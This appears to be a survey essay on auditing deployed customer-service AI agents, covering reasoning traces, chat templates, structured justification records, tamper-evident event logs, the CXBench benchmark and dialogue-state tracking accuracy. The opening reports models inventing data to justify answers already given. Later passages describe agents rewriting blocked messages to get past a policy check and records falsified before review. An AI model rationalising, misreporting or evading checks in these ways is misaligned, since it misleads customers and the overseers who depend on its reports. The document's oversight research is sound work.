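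The models generally reasoned at length on the isolated tasks, but in conversation they tended to answer early and justify the answer afterwards, sometimes with invented data. In one example, the instructions gave sunset as 19:57. The model recommended a train arriving at 9:27pm and gave sunset as 9:20pm, so its explanation contradicted both the instructions and its own answer. Kartáč and colleagues suggest that models may invent such data to rationalise a wrong answer they have already given. Telling the models to take more time over questions that needed reasoning improved some scores but didn't make the responses longer.

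A deployer that logs these explanations would keep justifications written after the fact, even though they appear in the same message as the answer. A reasoning model would avoid this by finishing its thought block before it replies. Kartáč and colleagues consider such models impractical for task-oriented conversation because of the delay and cost. How much the delay matters will depend on the channel, since a customer on the phone notices a pause of several seconds more than one waiting for an email.

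### What the model could still read

An accurate log of thought blocks can still mislead an investigator about what was in the model's input. Before each pass, software called a chat template turns the stored messages into the single text that the model reads, and many templates leave out old reasoning to save space.

Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes how this works for Qwen-3, a family of open models. The template finds the latest message that came from the user rather than a tool, keeps the thought blocks after it, and removes all earlier ones. The model can follow its own plan through a series of tool calls, but it loses the plan when the user writes again.

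Other systems let the deployer choose whether the model keeps its earlier reasoning. *Thinking history*, documentation from the model-hosting company Fireworks AI, describes an "interleaved" mode that drops reasoning from before the latest user message and a "preserved" mode that keeps it. For agents that alternate between reasoning and tool calls, Fireworks AI requires the deployer's software to send the earlier reasoning back with each new request. If a programmer forgets this step, the model can lose its reasoning in the middle of a task while the log still has all of it.

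Suppose that while searching for a Friday room, the travel agent wrote, "If the customer changes the night, search again." The log keeps this note. The customer's next message changes the night, and when it arrives, a template like Qwen-3's removes the note from the model's input. The agent then books without searching. An investigator with only the log might conclude that the agent disregarded its plan, when the plan was no longer available to it. Turning on the preserved mode might fix the problem.

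To avoid this confusion, the deployer has to save the exact input text the model received at each step, as well as the reasoning it produced. A replay also has to start from that input text. Some model suppliers hide the reasoning or return only a summary, so the deployer may not have the original to save.

### Questions the model must answer before it acts

Free text is hard to search and compare across thousands of conversations, and a model can leave out the one point that matters. A company can instead make the model answer fixed questions. Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025) describe such a method in *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, as used in Parlant, a framework for customer-service agents. All three work at Emcie, which makes Parlant.

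The company using Parlant writes guidelines of the form "When X, then Y". It also links each tool to at least one guideline, and the agent can use a tool only while a linked guideline is active. A message from a customer goes through three modules, each of which calls a language model:

1. The guideline proposer scores how strongly each guideline applies, from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more activates it.
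2. The tool caller decides which tools to use and with what values. New results can activate further guidelines, so the first two modules may run several times.
3. The message generator drafts a reply, checks it and revises it if necessary, up to five times.

In each module, the model has to fill in a JSON form, a structured text with named fields, before giving its result. It repeats information in some fields and gives a judgement and a reason in others. The guideline proposer, for example, has to establish whether the agent has already followed a guideline and whether it should do so again. An instruction to offer a two-for-one deal applies once, while an instruction never to recommend pineapple applies throughout the order. The message generator has to list every fact and service in its draft, with the source of each.

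For the hotel booking, part of the tool caller's form might look like this:

```
last_customer_message:      the Mill Hotel is fine, but Saturday
most_recent_customer_inquiry_or_need:  a room on Saturday 21 March
name:                       book_room
subtleties_to_be_aware_of:  the only search so far was for Friday
applicability_rationale:    Saturday availability is unknown
applicability_score:        3
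should_run:                 false
```

The first field makes the model copy out the customer's change of mind just before it decides. Karov and colleagues rely on language models' tendency to make better use of information near the end of their input. They suggest that the repetition also strengthens the link between an instruction and the current case, but they did not test this.

The tests covered 87 scenarios, 22 for the guideline proposer alone and 65 for the whole process. Versions of GPT-4o ran each scenario five times with the fixed questions, with free reasoning and with no written reasoning. For most scenarios, another language model judged whether the reply met the stated criteria.

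| Method | Guideline scenarios | Whole-process scenarios | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 70.4% | 85.3% | 81.5% |
| Free reasoning | 80.9% | 87.8% | 86.1% |
| Fixed questions | 84.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% |

The overall difference between fixed questions and free reasoning is three or four scenarios out of 87. The comparison also favoured the fixed questions, because the worked examples in their prompts showed the model how to reason, while those for free reasoning gave only the expected result. Karov and colleagues acknowledge that the test set was modest and call for tests on scenarios that they had not used while developing the method.

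The guideline proposer generated fewer tokens on average with the fixed questions than with free reasoning (289 versus 405). The tool caller generated more with the fixed questions (550 versus 180), as did the message generator (596 versus 330).

Karov and colleagues also claim that the forms make errors easier to find, because a designer can see which answer went wrong. They present no measurements of this, but it is plausible for some of the fields. Parlant runs a tool only if "should_run" is true, so that field determines the action in the same way as a slot that code reads. The model writes the rationale before the score, so the rationale may have influenced the score, but the software would still run the tool if the rationale were nonsense.

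Fixed questions also bring back some of the problem that free reasoning was supposed to solve, because a designer has to choose them in advance. Open fields such as "subtleties" reduce this problem by letting the model record things the designer did not expect.

### A typed record as a condition of acting

In *TRACE*, Chang and Chang (2026) propose making a written justification compulsory. Their central rule is that an agent may make no lasting change without a record that carries a verdict. They don't trust ordinary reasoning traces because a model can produce a plausible chain of thought from words that often occur together, whether or not those words led to the answer. They would break the justification into fields that other software can check.

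The basic record has 33 fields, which cover the claim and its type, the premises, the evidence, the objections, the result of each test and the history of revisions. A version for causal claims adds ten more. Any program can write a record, including a single call to a language model, though Chang and Chang also specify an eight-stage procedure. The verdict can be accept, qualify, revise, defer or reject. A stored record never changes, and corrections appear as new revisions.

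The component that carries out the action reads the record and uses its own policy to decide whether to proceed. It must not treat an incomplete or unreadable record as permission, and it must add its decision to the record. A component with a cautious policy may refuse an action even when the verdict is "accept".

Here are two invented records for the hotel booking, reduced to eleven fields. A "warrant" is the assumption that connects the premises to the claim, a "defeater" is something that would overturn the claim, and a "gate" is a test that the record must pass.

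| Field | The writer notices the change | The writer misses the change |
|---|---|---|
| claim_text | The customer wants the Mill Hotel on Friday | The customer wants the Mill Hotel on Friday |
| claim_type | Factual | Factual |
| premises | She asked for Friday and accepted the offer | She asked for Friday and accepted the offer |
| warrants | Accepting a hotel means accepting the night offered | Accepting a hotel means accepting the night offered |
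| evidence | Messages at 09:14:02 and 09:14:41 | Messages at 09:14:02 and 09:14:41 |
| defeaters | The later message changes the night to Saturday | None |
| failed_gates | Evidence contradicts the claim | None |
| missing | Price and availability for Saturday | None |
| repair | Search again, then confirm the date | None |
| final_status | Reject | Accept |
| consumer_actions | Booking held | Booking made |

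The record on the left would have saved the booking. The warrant is particularly useful because it states an assumption that the agent's original reasoning trace left implicit. But the record on the right is also internally consistent, and it even cites the message that contradicts it.

Chang and Chang acknowledge that the gates, like any format check, can pass a record whose contents are false. They guard against this with fields that show where each piece of evidence came from and tests that remove a decisive piece to see whether the verdict changes.

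Chang and Chang also acknowledge that TRACE does not improve reasoning by itself, that its scores measure compliance with a stated policy and not the quality of reasoning in general, and that the stages that depend on a language model may be unreliable. The paper has no experimental results, but it specifies an experiment in which two identical agents work through the same tasks and only one is subject to the records. If that agent does no better than the other, Chang and Chang would regard the schema as "an archive, not an instrument".

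If the software enforces the rule, a deployer can tell that the booking went ahead partly because the record carried an "accept" verdict. The record still doesn't explain how the model came to propose Friday.

### Checking each step against the evidence

A company could also leave the reasoning in free text and have software check it one step at a time before the agent acts. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Before You Commit*, developed such a check for question answering. They divide a trace into steps and give each step, s_l, a support score between 0 and 1:

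```
support(s_l | x, H_l, E_l)
```

Here x is the task, H_l is the reasoning before that step, and E_l is the evidence available at that moment, such as documents and tool results. A step fails if its score is below 0.5. E_l excludes later evidence because it could confirm a guess without showing that the agent had grounds for it.

The full method, SAVER, has one language model write four candidate lines of reasoning, each from a different angle. The system selects two for an audit, which looks for six faults:

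- a missing assumption
- a precondition that does not hold
- an unjustified inference
- circular reasoning
- a contradiction
- an overgeneralisation

It then edits only the faulty steps and repeats the audit, up to ten times. In one example, the model estimated an arena's capacity at 3,500 to 4,000 and settled on 3,700. The audit flagged the number as unjustified, and the repaired version took the figure from a retrieved source.

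On HotpotQA with a small Llama model, 81% of SAVER's traces contained no detected faults, compared with 25% for ordinary free reasoning. Yuan and colleagues measured the faults with the same audit that guided the repairs, so some improvement was almost certain. The auditor also uses the same underlying model that produced the reasoning, so it may share that model's mistakes.

When Yuan and colleagues removed the repair stage, the share of fault-free traces fell from 81% to 34%, but the share of exactly correct answers barely changed, from 43.7% to 44.0%. The repairs may have corrected some answers and spoiled others, or many of the answers may never have depended on the repaired steps.

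Yuan and colleagues call a step "faithful" when the evidence supports it, which doesn't mean that the stated reasons produced the action. In the hotel case, a check of this kind could flag the sentence "I have everything I need", because the agent had not searched for Saturday. If the agent had written "The customer accepted the Mill Hotel, so I will book it", the conversation would have supported each part. But the agent could still have taken the date from its earlier search without mentioning it, so there would have been no step about the date to check.

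## The case for recording events and checking the procedure

The travel agent could book the Mill Hotel without writing anything about the date, but its tool call had to include a check-in date, which the event log kept. Supporters of event logs argue that it is enough for the deployer to prove what the customer wrote and confirmed, what the agent read and executed, the order of these events, and whether each required step took place. On this view, the deployer need not settle what the model "really" thought.

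Nian and colleagues define the subject of an audit in this way. It covers actions that a policy could apply to, such as tool calls, database queries, approvals and handovers to another agent, and leaves out the model's internal states. They concentrate on rules that software can evaluate from a record, for example that a certain tool requires the user's prior approval. The travel company's rule might be that the agent must read back the hotel, the date and the number of nights, and may book only what the customer then accepts. For a booking b, the check would be:

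```
b complies if the log contains a read-back r and an acceptance c with

  time(r) < time(c) < time(b)
  the same hotel, check-in and nights in r and b
  no customer message between r and b that changes any of them
```

The Mill Hotel booking would fail the check even if the agent's offer at 09:14:09 counted as the read-back, because the user accepted the hotel and changed the night in the same message. Code can compare the times and the values, but recognizing "fine, but Saturday" as both an acceptance and a change takes some understanding of language.

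### A claim that a log can settle

The claim "Our agent confirms every booking" is too vague to check. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies, before anyone reaches a verdict, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The travel company could instead claim that every hotel booking the agent made in March 2026 met version 3 of the read-back rule. The records to check it against could be the agent's log, the chat provider's copy of the messages and the hotels' reservation lists.

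A single proven breach contradicts such a claim. The Mill Hotel booking is enough if the message log for that conversation is complete, since the breach consists of something missing. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the company needs evidence that every booking was recorded and a valid read-back for each one. If the evidence neither contradicts nor supports the claim, the auditor calls it undecidable and names the record that would have settled it. Zhao adapted this method from the assurance work of accountants, who test an organisation's statements against criteria fixed beforehand. He adds that even complete records can't show what the person who gave an approval understood or intended.

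A logged confirmation can also prove less than it seems to. In Zhao's constructed case, an agent emails a document after the user confirms in the chat window, and the agent logs the confirmation. The email breaks company policy, which requires a permission from a separate authorisation server naming the recipient and the attachment, because the server has no such permission. The log entry shows only that the interface registered a confirmation under that user's account. A travel customer's yes to "Shall I go ahead?" is similarly weak evidence, because nothing links her answer to a particular date. A useful entry would include the exact values she saw when she agreed.

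### What an entry needs

A fuller entry for the hotel booking might look like this:

```
09:14:44  tool call      book_room
          hotel          Mill Hotel    from result 09:14:06
          check-in       2026-03-20    from search 09:14:05,

from message 09:14:02
          nights         1             no explicit source
          confirmation   none
          model          build of 2 March
          prompt         version 31
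          tool schema    version 8
          rules          read-back rule, version 3
```

The company can tell from the version numbers which agent made the booking. According to Zhao, the log has to identify the model, the descriptions of its tools and the controls around it, such as an approval step, to show that the deployed agent is the documented one. If the company introduced the read-back rule on 25 March, the booking broke no rule in force when it was made.

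Recording an action's arguments is just as necessary, but a deployer can follow current guidance and still omit them. Zhao points out that AIMS, a draft internet standard for identifying AI agents, lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not the arguments that determine its effect.

The log should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, rewrites the text and gets a person's approval on the second try. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the message was routine or a way around the policy.

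### Where "Friday" came from

The source of each argument is its provenance, and a log can represent it as a chain of dependencies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of this research, describe an agent's run as a graph. Its nodes include messages, tool results and the individual parameters that the model generates for a tool call. An investigator can therefore start from one value and work backwards:

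```
book_room, check-in = 2026-03-20         09:14:44
  <- search_rooms, date = 2026-03-20     09:14:05
    <- "double room, Leeds, Fri 20 March"  09:14:02
```

"Friday" came from the customer's opening message. Her second message affected the booking, because the agent would not have booked the hotel if she hadn't accepted it, but the new date in that message never reached the tool call.

How much this chain proves depends on how the software obtained it. If code copied the date from the search into the booking, it can record the link as it copies, and the link is certain. If the model wrote the call, the company can require it to cite a source for each value, but the model also writes the citation, which could be wrong. The company can also match values afterwards, but Friday appears in both the opening message and the search, so the model could have taken it from either. Wang and colleagues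 call this a candidate link, meaning that content may have passed from one place to another. Matching works tolerably for a full date but is useless for the number of nights, because the digit 1 appears all over the log.

The uncertainty about Friday does not affect the complaint, because both routes lead back to the same message. The graph can also separate influence from support. Wang and colleagues note that a false item in an agent's memory can cause an action while supporting nothing. The opening message influenced the booking but no longer supported it by 09:14:44, because the customer had withdrawn the date.

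### Making later changes visible

A log is weak evidence in a dispute if the company could have edited it after the complaint. Nian and colleagues grade protection in four levels, from none, through append-only storage and hash chains, to digital signatures that outsiders can verify. Append-only storage accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones. A hash chain links the entries mathematically. *aiAuthZ*, a 2026 paper on controlling what agents may do, gives the construction, in which row n stores

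```
h_n = SHA-256(h_{n-1}, n, fields_n)
```

*aiAuthZ* (2026) uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a short fingerprint. If an employee later changes Friday to Saturday in the booking row, the row no longer matches its fingerprint, and a check of the chain detects the change. An administrator with full access could hide the change by recomputing the fingerprints for that row and every later one. The company can detect this only if someone keeps a recent fingerprint where the administrator can't alter it. The fingerprints cover digests of the messages, not the encrypted messages, so the company can erase a customer's messages, and any personal data in them, without breaking the chain.

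*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that outsiders must still trust a company that runs its own append-only log. The company could have left something out before the chain began to protect the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the study of coding agents behind the experiment with 28 planted falsehoods that Zhao cites, also reports omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several in one reply, the software refused the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. Refusals for this reason or for a faulty argument left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although each record looked orderly and complete.

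Careful reading doesn't reliably expose such problems. When Dai and colleagues altered one entry in each of 115 records, one model flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. A panel of people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

A separate log written outside the agent's software did much better. It stored all traffic to and from the model, along with the programs started and files changed. Code then looked for entries that appeared in only one of the two accounts. With the comparison rules fixed before the runs, this check detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

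Even an outside log can miss a falsehood if it records the data only after the data has been changed. Dai and colleagues built a case in which the software changed a failed test into a pass before the model saw it. The traffic to the model matched the false record, and only the test program's own log showed the failure. A travel company faces the same risk. If its own software changed Saturday to Friday before passing the customer's message on, the agent's log and the model supplier's copy would both show Friday, and the company would need the chat provider's copy to find the error.

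### A common format

Logs from different suppliers are easier to check if they use the same names. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has conventions for AI agents. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. The *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define separate spans for creating an agent, invoking one, running a workflow and executing a tool. The *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* cover calls in which a model generates a response or requests a tool. In the hotel case, the model's request to book and the booking itself would therefore be separate spans, which helps an investigator see whether the software changed anything in between.

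OpenTelemetry's official pages give its AI conventions the status "Development", and the conventions have changed often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in each release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. OpenTelemetry says that recording software built for version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old format by default and switch only when someone opts in. One agent may therefore produce logs in two formats, and a search for the new field name would miss every call recorded under the old one. A deployer should store the version of the conventions with the log.

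### Right outcomes, wrong procedure

Two agents can file the same payment dispute while only one gives the customer a notice that the regulations require. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for measuring how often this happens. It has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. The agent talks to a customer played by a language model and uses tools to look up records, check conditions, issue notices and prepare drafts.

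Yu and colleagues extracted 55 obligations from regulatory materials and merged duplicates to make 53 rule cards. Each card ties an obligation to evidence in the log. One concerns Regulation E, the American rules on electronic payments:

| Part of the card | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | Regulation E, on written confirmation of a reported error |
| Applies when | The customer reports the error orally and the bank requires written confirmation |
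| Required behaviour | Tell the customer about the requirement and where to send the confirmation |
| Evidence | A message with that information |
| Test | The message comes before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft dispute |

The test simplifies the regulation, which requires the bank to give this information when the customer reports the error. Yu and colleagues chose a later point that is easy to find in a log.

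The agent can prepare a draft but cannot submit it. After the customer confirms, the runtime (the software that carries out the agent's tool calls) checks that the draft's important fields match what the customer confirmed, then submits it. The runtime also keeps an append-only event log.

After each run, one program compares the final business records with what the customer wanted. Another checks the log for the order of steps, permissions, and whether the submitted values match the confirmed ones. GPT-5.6 Sol then judges whether the run met requirements that depend on meaning, such as a ban on misleading promises, and cites a log entry for each finding. A run fails on process if the coded checks or the model's findings include even one failure.

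Seven models each attempted every task once, for a total of 840 runs. Of these, 582 (69.3%) reached the right outcome, but only 116 (13.8%) also passed the process checks. Four out of five runs that looked successful from the final records had failed at least one process check.

| Domain | Right outcome | Right outcome and process |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 94.3% | 5.7% |
| Government benefits | 84.3% | 4.3% |
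| Insurance | 80.7% | 17.9% |
| Utilities | 75.7% | 26.4% |
| Telecommunications | 67.1% | 26.4% |
| Healthcare | 13.6% | 2.1% |

The process checks also revealed a difference between two models with the same outcome score. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash both reached the right outcome in 77.5% of tasks, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7% and DeepSeek in 13.3%.

In one insurance run, as in the hotel booking, a correction halfway through left an earlier step out of date. The agent drafted a request to review a total loss and gave the customer the required notices. It then corrected the draft, the customer confirmed the new version, and the runtime submitted it. The outcome was right, but the log showed that the agent had never checked whether the caller had authority to report the claim. The judge also found that the agent had not properly linked the earlier notices to the corrected draft.

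The most notable insurance rule that runs broke required the agent to read a summary of the policy before checking the caller's authority. Of the 466 runs that had the right outcome but a failed process, 47 broke this rule. It comes from a company's workflow, not from a regulation, so the figure of 13.8% doesn't mean that the other runs broke the law.

### How far to trust the judge

In 329 of those 466 runs, only the model judge found the failure, so the result depends heavily on its accuracy. An expert in software engineering labelled 120 runs by GPT-5.4 mini, and the judge agreed on 106 of them, or 88.3%. The expert confirmed 83 of the 87 failures that the judge reported, but failed 10 of the 33 runs that the judge had passed. On this sample, the judge was more often too lenient than too strict. Yu and colleagues had used the same runs to refine the judge, so its accuracy on new runs could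 be lower.

GPT-6 Astra also judged 720 of the runs. Under this second judge, the share that passed both checks rose from 13.9% to 14.7%, and the two judges' process verdicts agreed in 92.2% of runs. Some of that agreement was guaranteed because the coded checks were identical under both judges. The two models also come from the same company, so they may miss the same errors.

GPT-5.4 passed both checks in 20.8% of tasks when the runtime submitted drafts and in 0.8% when the agent did, but the checks themselves banned submission by the agent. Without the checks on how submission took place, the second figure rose to 18.3%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. The comparison is also hard to interpret because the paper describes both modes as using the same recorded runs, with nothing rerun, yet their outcome rates differ. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that control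 over submission makes an agent follow the rest of the procedure. Giving the runtime that control does guarantee that the submitted fields match the ones the customer confirmed, which would have saved the hotel booking if the confirmation had included the date.

The customers and business records were synthetic. Software engineers and industry collaborators reviewed the rules, and Yu and colleagues say that their work doesn't certify the legal interpretations. Genesys, which sells software for contact centres, helped fund the study and employs one of its authors. GPT-6 Astra served only as a judge, so the results don't show how well the strongest current models follow procedures.

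### Finding the fault when no rule points to it

Checking a known rule is easier than explaining a failure that nobody anticipated. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) observes that an agent can carry on. The effects of a bad early decision may then appear only many steps later.

Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, compared two ways of explaining such failures. They compared feature attribution, an older family of methods that estimate how much each input contributed to a prediction, with diagnosis from the log. They ran o4-mini on the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench. GPT-5 then read each log without access to the result and flagged problems in six categories, such as poor choice of tools or failure to recover from errors.

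GPT-5 flagged inconsistent tracking of the task's state in 52.6% of failed runs and 19.4% of successful ones. Runs with this flag succeeded 37.5% of the time, and runs without it 73.5%. Incorrect tool use, by contrast, was more common in successful runs, perhaps because the agent could recover from it.

For feature attribution, Chaduvula and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict success from the six flags, then applied SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs. Alignment with the customer's intent had the most influence on the predictions, followed by state tracking and correct tool use. This ranking describes the runs as a group, so an investigator can't use it to find which step went wrong in one booking, but can find that step in the log.

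The comparison was somewhat unfair to SHAP, which received only the six flags and not the messages or tool results. No method could have located a step from those flags alone. The study also provides little evidence about attribution applied directly to an agent's input. Its percentages fit 31 successes and 19 failures, but the paper reports 28 and 22. The state-tracking finding is still a useful lead, since a deployer can search its logs for conversations in which the customer changed a value and check whether the old value reached a tool call.

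Language models may not be reliable enough to do this diagnosis unaided. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) cites TRAIL, a 2025 benchmark on which leading models often failed to identify and diagnose errors in agents' logs. More complete logs seem to help. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites a study of multi-agent systems in which diagnosis improved by up to 76.5% when the log included the agents' inputs and execution context as well as their outputs. This gives deployers another reason to store the exact text the model received, even if they have no interest in the model's reasoning.

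### Two agents with the same log

The main objection to this position is that an event log can show that an agent followed the procedure but not why. Suppose two travel agents produce identical logs for a booking, in which they read back the hotel and the date, wait for a yes, and book. One agent does this for every customer, but the other does it only when a customer has hesitated, as this one did. When the next customer doesn't hesitate, the second agent skips the step, and the company could not have predicted this from the first log.

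A defender can reply that the company should make the step compulsory instead of predicting whether the agent will take it. If the runtime blocks any booking without a matching confirmation, or a flow fixes the order of steps in advance, both agents will behave the same way at this step. Comparing the date in the tool call with the last date the customer confirmed would have stopped the Mill Hotel booking, whichever error caused it. Such checks add little delay. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, software that checks tool calls before they run, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, though it also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

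For steps that the runtime can't enforce, the company can check many logs. If an agent reads the details back only to hesitant customers, the company will see the pattern once enough confident customers have booked. If n independent bookings contain no breach, the true breach rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so for 1,000 bookings without a breach it is below roughly 0.3%. This bound holds only while new bookings resemble the old ones. A breach that happens only when a hotel has unsold Friday rooms might never appear in the sample, and the company must restart the count for each new version of the model.

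The reply works best for rules about order and matching values. In CXBench's main test, the runtime enforced confirmation throughout, but most runs with the right outcome still failed on something else, often on what the agent had told the customer. The reply works least well when the procedure has a gap, as in the closed hotel pool case, where the refund rules conflicted. The company could see from an event log that the agent read both rules and paid, but it would have no required step to check the payment against.

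## How accurately a dialogue state is recorded

An event log stores the customer's messages word for word. A dialogue state is an interpretation of those messages, so it can be wrong even when all the software works as designed. When code acts on the state to make a booking, the saved state explains why the booking was made but doesn't show whether the customer asked for it. A state log is therefore much more useful to a deployer who knows how often the tracker interprets messages correctly.

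### Two scores that diverge

Researchers score a tracker by comparing its states with reference states that people wrote for the same conversations. *MultiWOZ 2.4* (Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz, 2021) defines the two usual measures. Slot accuracy is the average accuracy over all slots. Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns on which every slot is correct.

A tracker can do well on slot accuracy and badly on joint goal accuracy. Suppose a task has five slots, the tracker gets each one right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent:

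```
all five slots right on one turn:      0.97^5      = 0.86
all five right on eight turns running: (0.97^5)^8  = 0.30
```

Slot errors tend to occur together because one misreading can affect several slots. If a tracker mistakes a sentence about a restaurant for one about a hotel, it may get both the day and the number of people wrong. TRADE, a tracker from 2019, got 96.55% of slots right in a test with 30 slots. If its errors had been independent, at most 35% of turns would have been fully correct. The actual figure was 45.60%, because the errors were concentrated in fewer turns.

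Errors also persist from one turn to the next. Pyun, Park and Jo (2025), in *Improving Dialogue State Tracking through Combinatorial Search for In-Context Examples*, compute each state as the previous state plus the latest changes, so a wrong value stays until something replaces it. If such a tracker misses a change of date on the second of eight turns, and nobody mentions the date again, seven turns count as wrong, compared with one if it makes the same mistake on the last turn. A tracker that rereads the whole conversation at each turn, as CoDial does, may correct the error, though it could misread the same sentence again.

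Slot accuracy has a different weakness. Most slots are empty most of the time, so most of a tracker's score comes from leaving them empty. In the conversations that Ye and colleagues labelled, an average turn set only about 1.2 of the 30 slots. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a slot accuracy of 84.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though the model correctly copied only 20.7% of the values it had to take from the user's words.

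### Errors in the reference states

Most of these scores come from MultiWOZ, a set of about 10,000 written conversations about hotels, restaurants, trains and other travel services. According to Eric, Goel and colleagues (2019) in *MultiWOZ 2.1*, one crowdworker played a customer with an assigned goal, and another played the system, looking things up in a database and recording the customer's wishes through menus and free-text boxes. The recorded states contained typos and values in the wrong slot, and some values were recorded a turn late or not at all.

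Eric and colleagues had annotators correct the states, which changed over 32% of the state labels across 40% of turns. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (Zang, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) fixed further errors in 17.3% of utterances. Version 2.3 dealt mainly with labels for the purpose of each message, such as asking or informing. For version 2.4, Ye and colleagues started from version 2.1 and corrected the 2,000 conversations reserved for validation and testing. They did this themselves instead of hiring crowdworkers, going through everything twice over a month. Their corrections affected 41% of turns and 65% of conversations.

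Yet 97.9% of the individual slot values stayed the same between versions 2.1 and 2.4. If version 2.4 is right, the human labels in version 2.1 had a slot accuracy of about 98% and a joint goal accuracy of only about 59%, even after a round of correction. Some of the changes only standardised spelling, such as "guest houses" to "guest house", but an exact comparison counts these as errors too.

The choice of labels can change a tracker's score more than most improvements to the tracker do. *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.2% joint goal accuracy on version 2.1 and 77.3% on version 2.4. The two versions have the same training labels, so the 19-point difference comes almost entirely from the validation and test labels.

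Even the corrected labels involve judgement. "I am looking for a hotel with 4 stars" could mean a hotel rather than a guest house, or any place to stay. Ye and colleagues settled such cases by reading the whole conversation, while the students who checked their work tended to consider only what had come before. A travel company reviewing a saved state after a complaint faces the same choice. A reviewer who has read the whole conversation may blame the tracker for omitting information that the customer gave only later.

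A company that measures its own tracker should have two people independently label the same sample of turns. If they disagree on 5% of the turns, the company can't trust a measured difference of 2% between two trackers.

### Missed, invented and overwritten values

A tracker can miss a value. In one test conversation, the language model leaves the hotel's name blank even though a user asks for information about the Warkworth House and a companion adds that they are curious about its history.

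The model can also record something the user never said. Another user asks for a Mediterranean restaurant, and a companion suggests looking at options in the centre. The model correctly records the food but also records that the user has no preference about the area. Song and colleagues give both examples.

Finally, a tracker can overwrite a correct value with a wrong one. Suppose a customer has chosen a hotel for Saturday and then asks for a restaurant table on Friday evening. If the tracker puts Friday in the hotel's check-in slot, the state loses the correct day. Human annotators make similar mistakes. One of the original MultiWOZ labels gives "Thursday" as a train's departure time.

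These errors have different consequences under a rule like the travel company's version 12. If a required value is missing, the agent asks for it again, which is irritating but safe. An invented or overwritten value fills the slot, so the agent goes ahead. A missed correction has the same effect because the old value is still in the slot.

Joint goal accuracy treats all these errors alike. A company can separate them by measuring precision, the share of recorded values that are right, and recall, the share of the right values that were recorded. Hegde, Kesiraju and colleagues (2025) measured both for small open models on MultiWOZ 2.4 in *Factors affecting the in-context learning abilities of LLMs for dialogue state tracking*. Mistral-7B reached a precision of 74.8% and a recall of 83.1%, even though the researchers gave it the services each conversation concerned.

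They also compared two ways of questioning another small model, OLMo-7B. Its recall was 78.3% when it filled in one named slot at a time, but 53.3% when it had to produce the whole list of slots and values. Precision hardly changed. This supports CoDial's practice of asking about every slot separately, at least for small models.

### Scores of recent trackers

General-purpose language models are often worse at recording dialogue state than much smaller models trained for the task. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone and then in a system where small trained models first decided which slots the conversation had filled and Claude supplied only the values. Pyun and colleagues did not train the language model for the task but gave it labelled examples chosen to resemble the current conversation. Su and colleagues trained a T5 model, an older, smaller kind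 of language model, to complete a summary of the state.

| Source | Tracker | Labels | Joint goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | MultiWOZ 2.2 | 32.5% to 38.4% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Trained slot selection, then Claude | MultiWOZ 2.2 | 65.2% |
| Pyun and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo with chosen examples | MultiWOZ 2.4 | 64.2% |
| Su and colleagues | Trained T5 | MultiWOZ 2.4 | 77.3% |

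Claude's large improvement in the combined system suggests that its main difficulty was deciding which slots to fill. Some of that difficulty may come from annotation conventions. When the system mentioned that a museum was in the centre and the user said "sounds good", some annotators recorded that the user wanted the centre and others didn't. A model working from instructions has to guess at these habits, which a trained model can learn.

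*Beyond More Context* (Lin, 2025) reports higher scores of 89.35% on MultiWOZ 2.4 and 92.01% on SGD, a larger set of conversations covering 26 services. Both figures need independent confirmation. Lin's scores for individual services on MultiWOZ 2.4 range from 68% to 84%, and it is hard to see how the overall score could be higher, since it requires every service to be right. Another headline figure, 85.57%, also appears as a result from experiments where Lin gave the model the correct services in advance.

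Dialogue state is harder still to record accurately from speech. *Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025) reports that the best trained model, based on Gemma 3 12B, scored 43.0% on SpokenWOZ, a set of spoken conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 26.5% without being trained on that set. Such a system first has to transcribe the caller's words, and a misheard hotel name is an error in every later state.

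None of the language models in these tests is among the strongest available in late 2026, and newer ones may well do better. Speed limits which models a deployer can use. In Zhu and colleagues' system, Claude took almost four seconds per turn to extract the values, which is a long silence on a telephone call.

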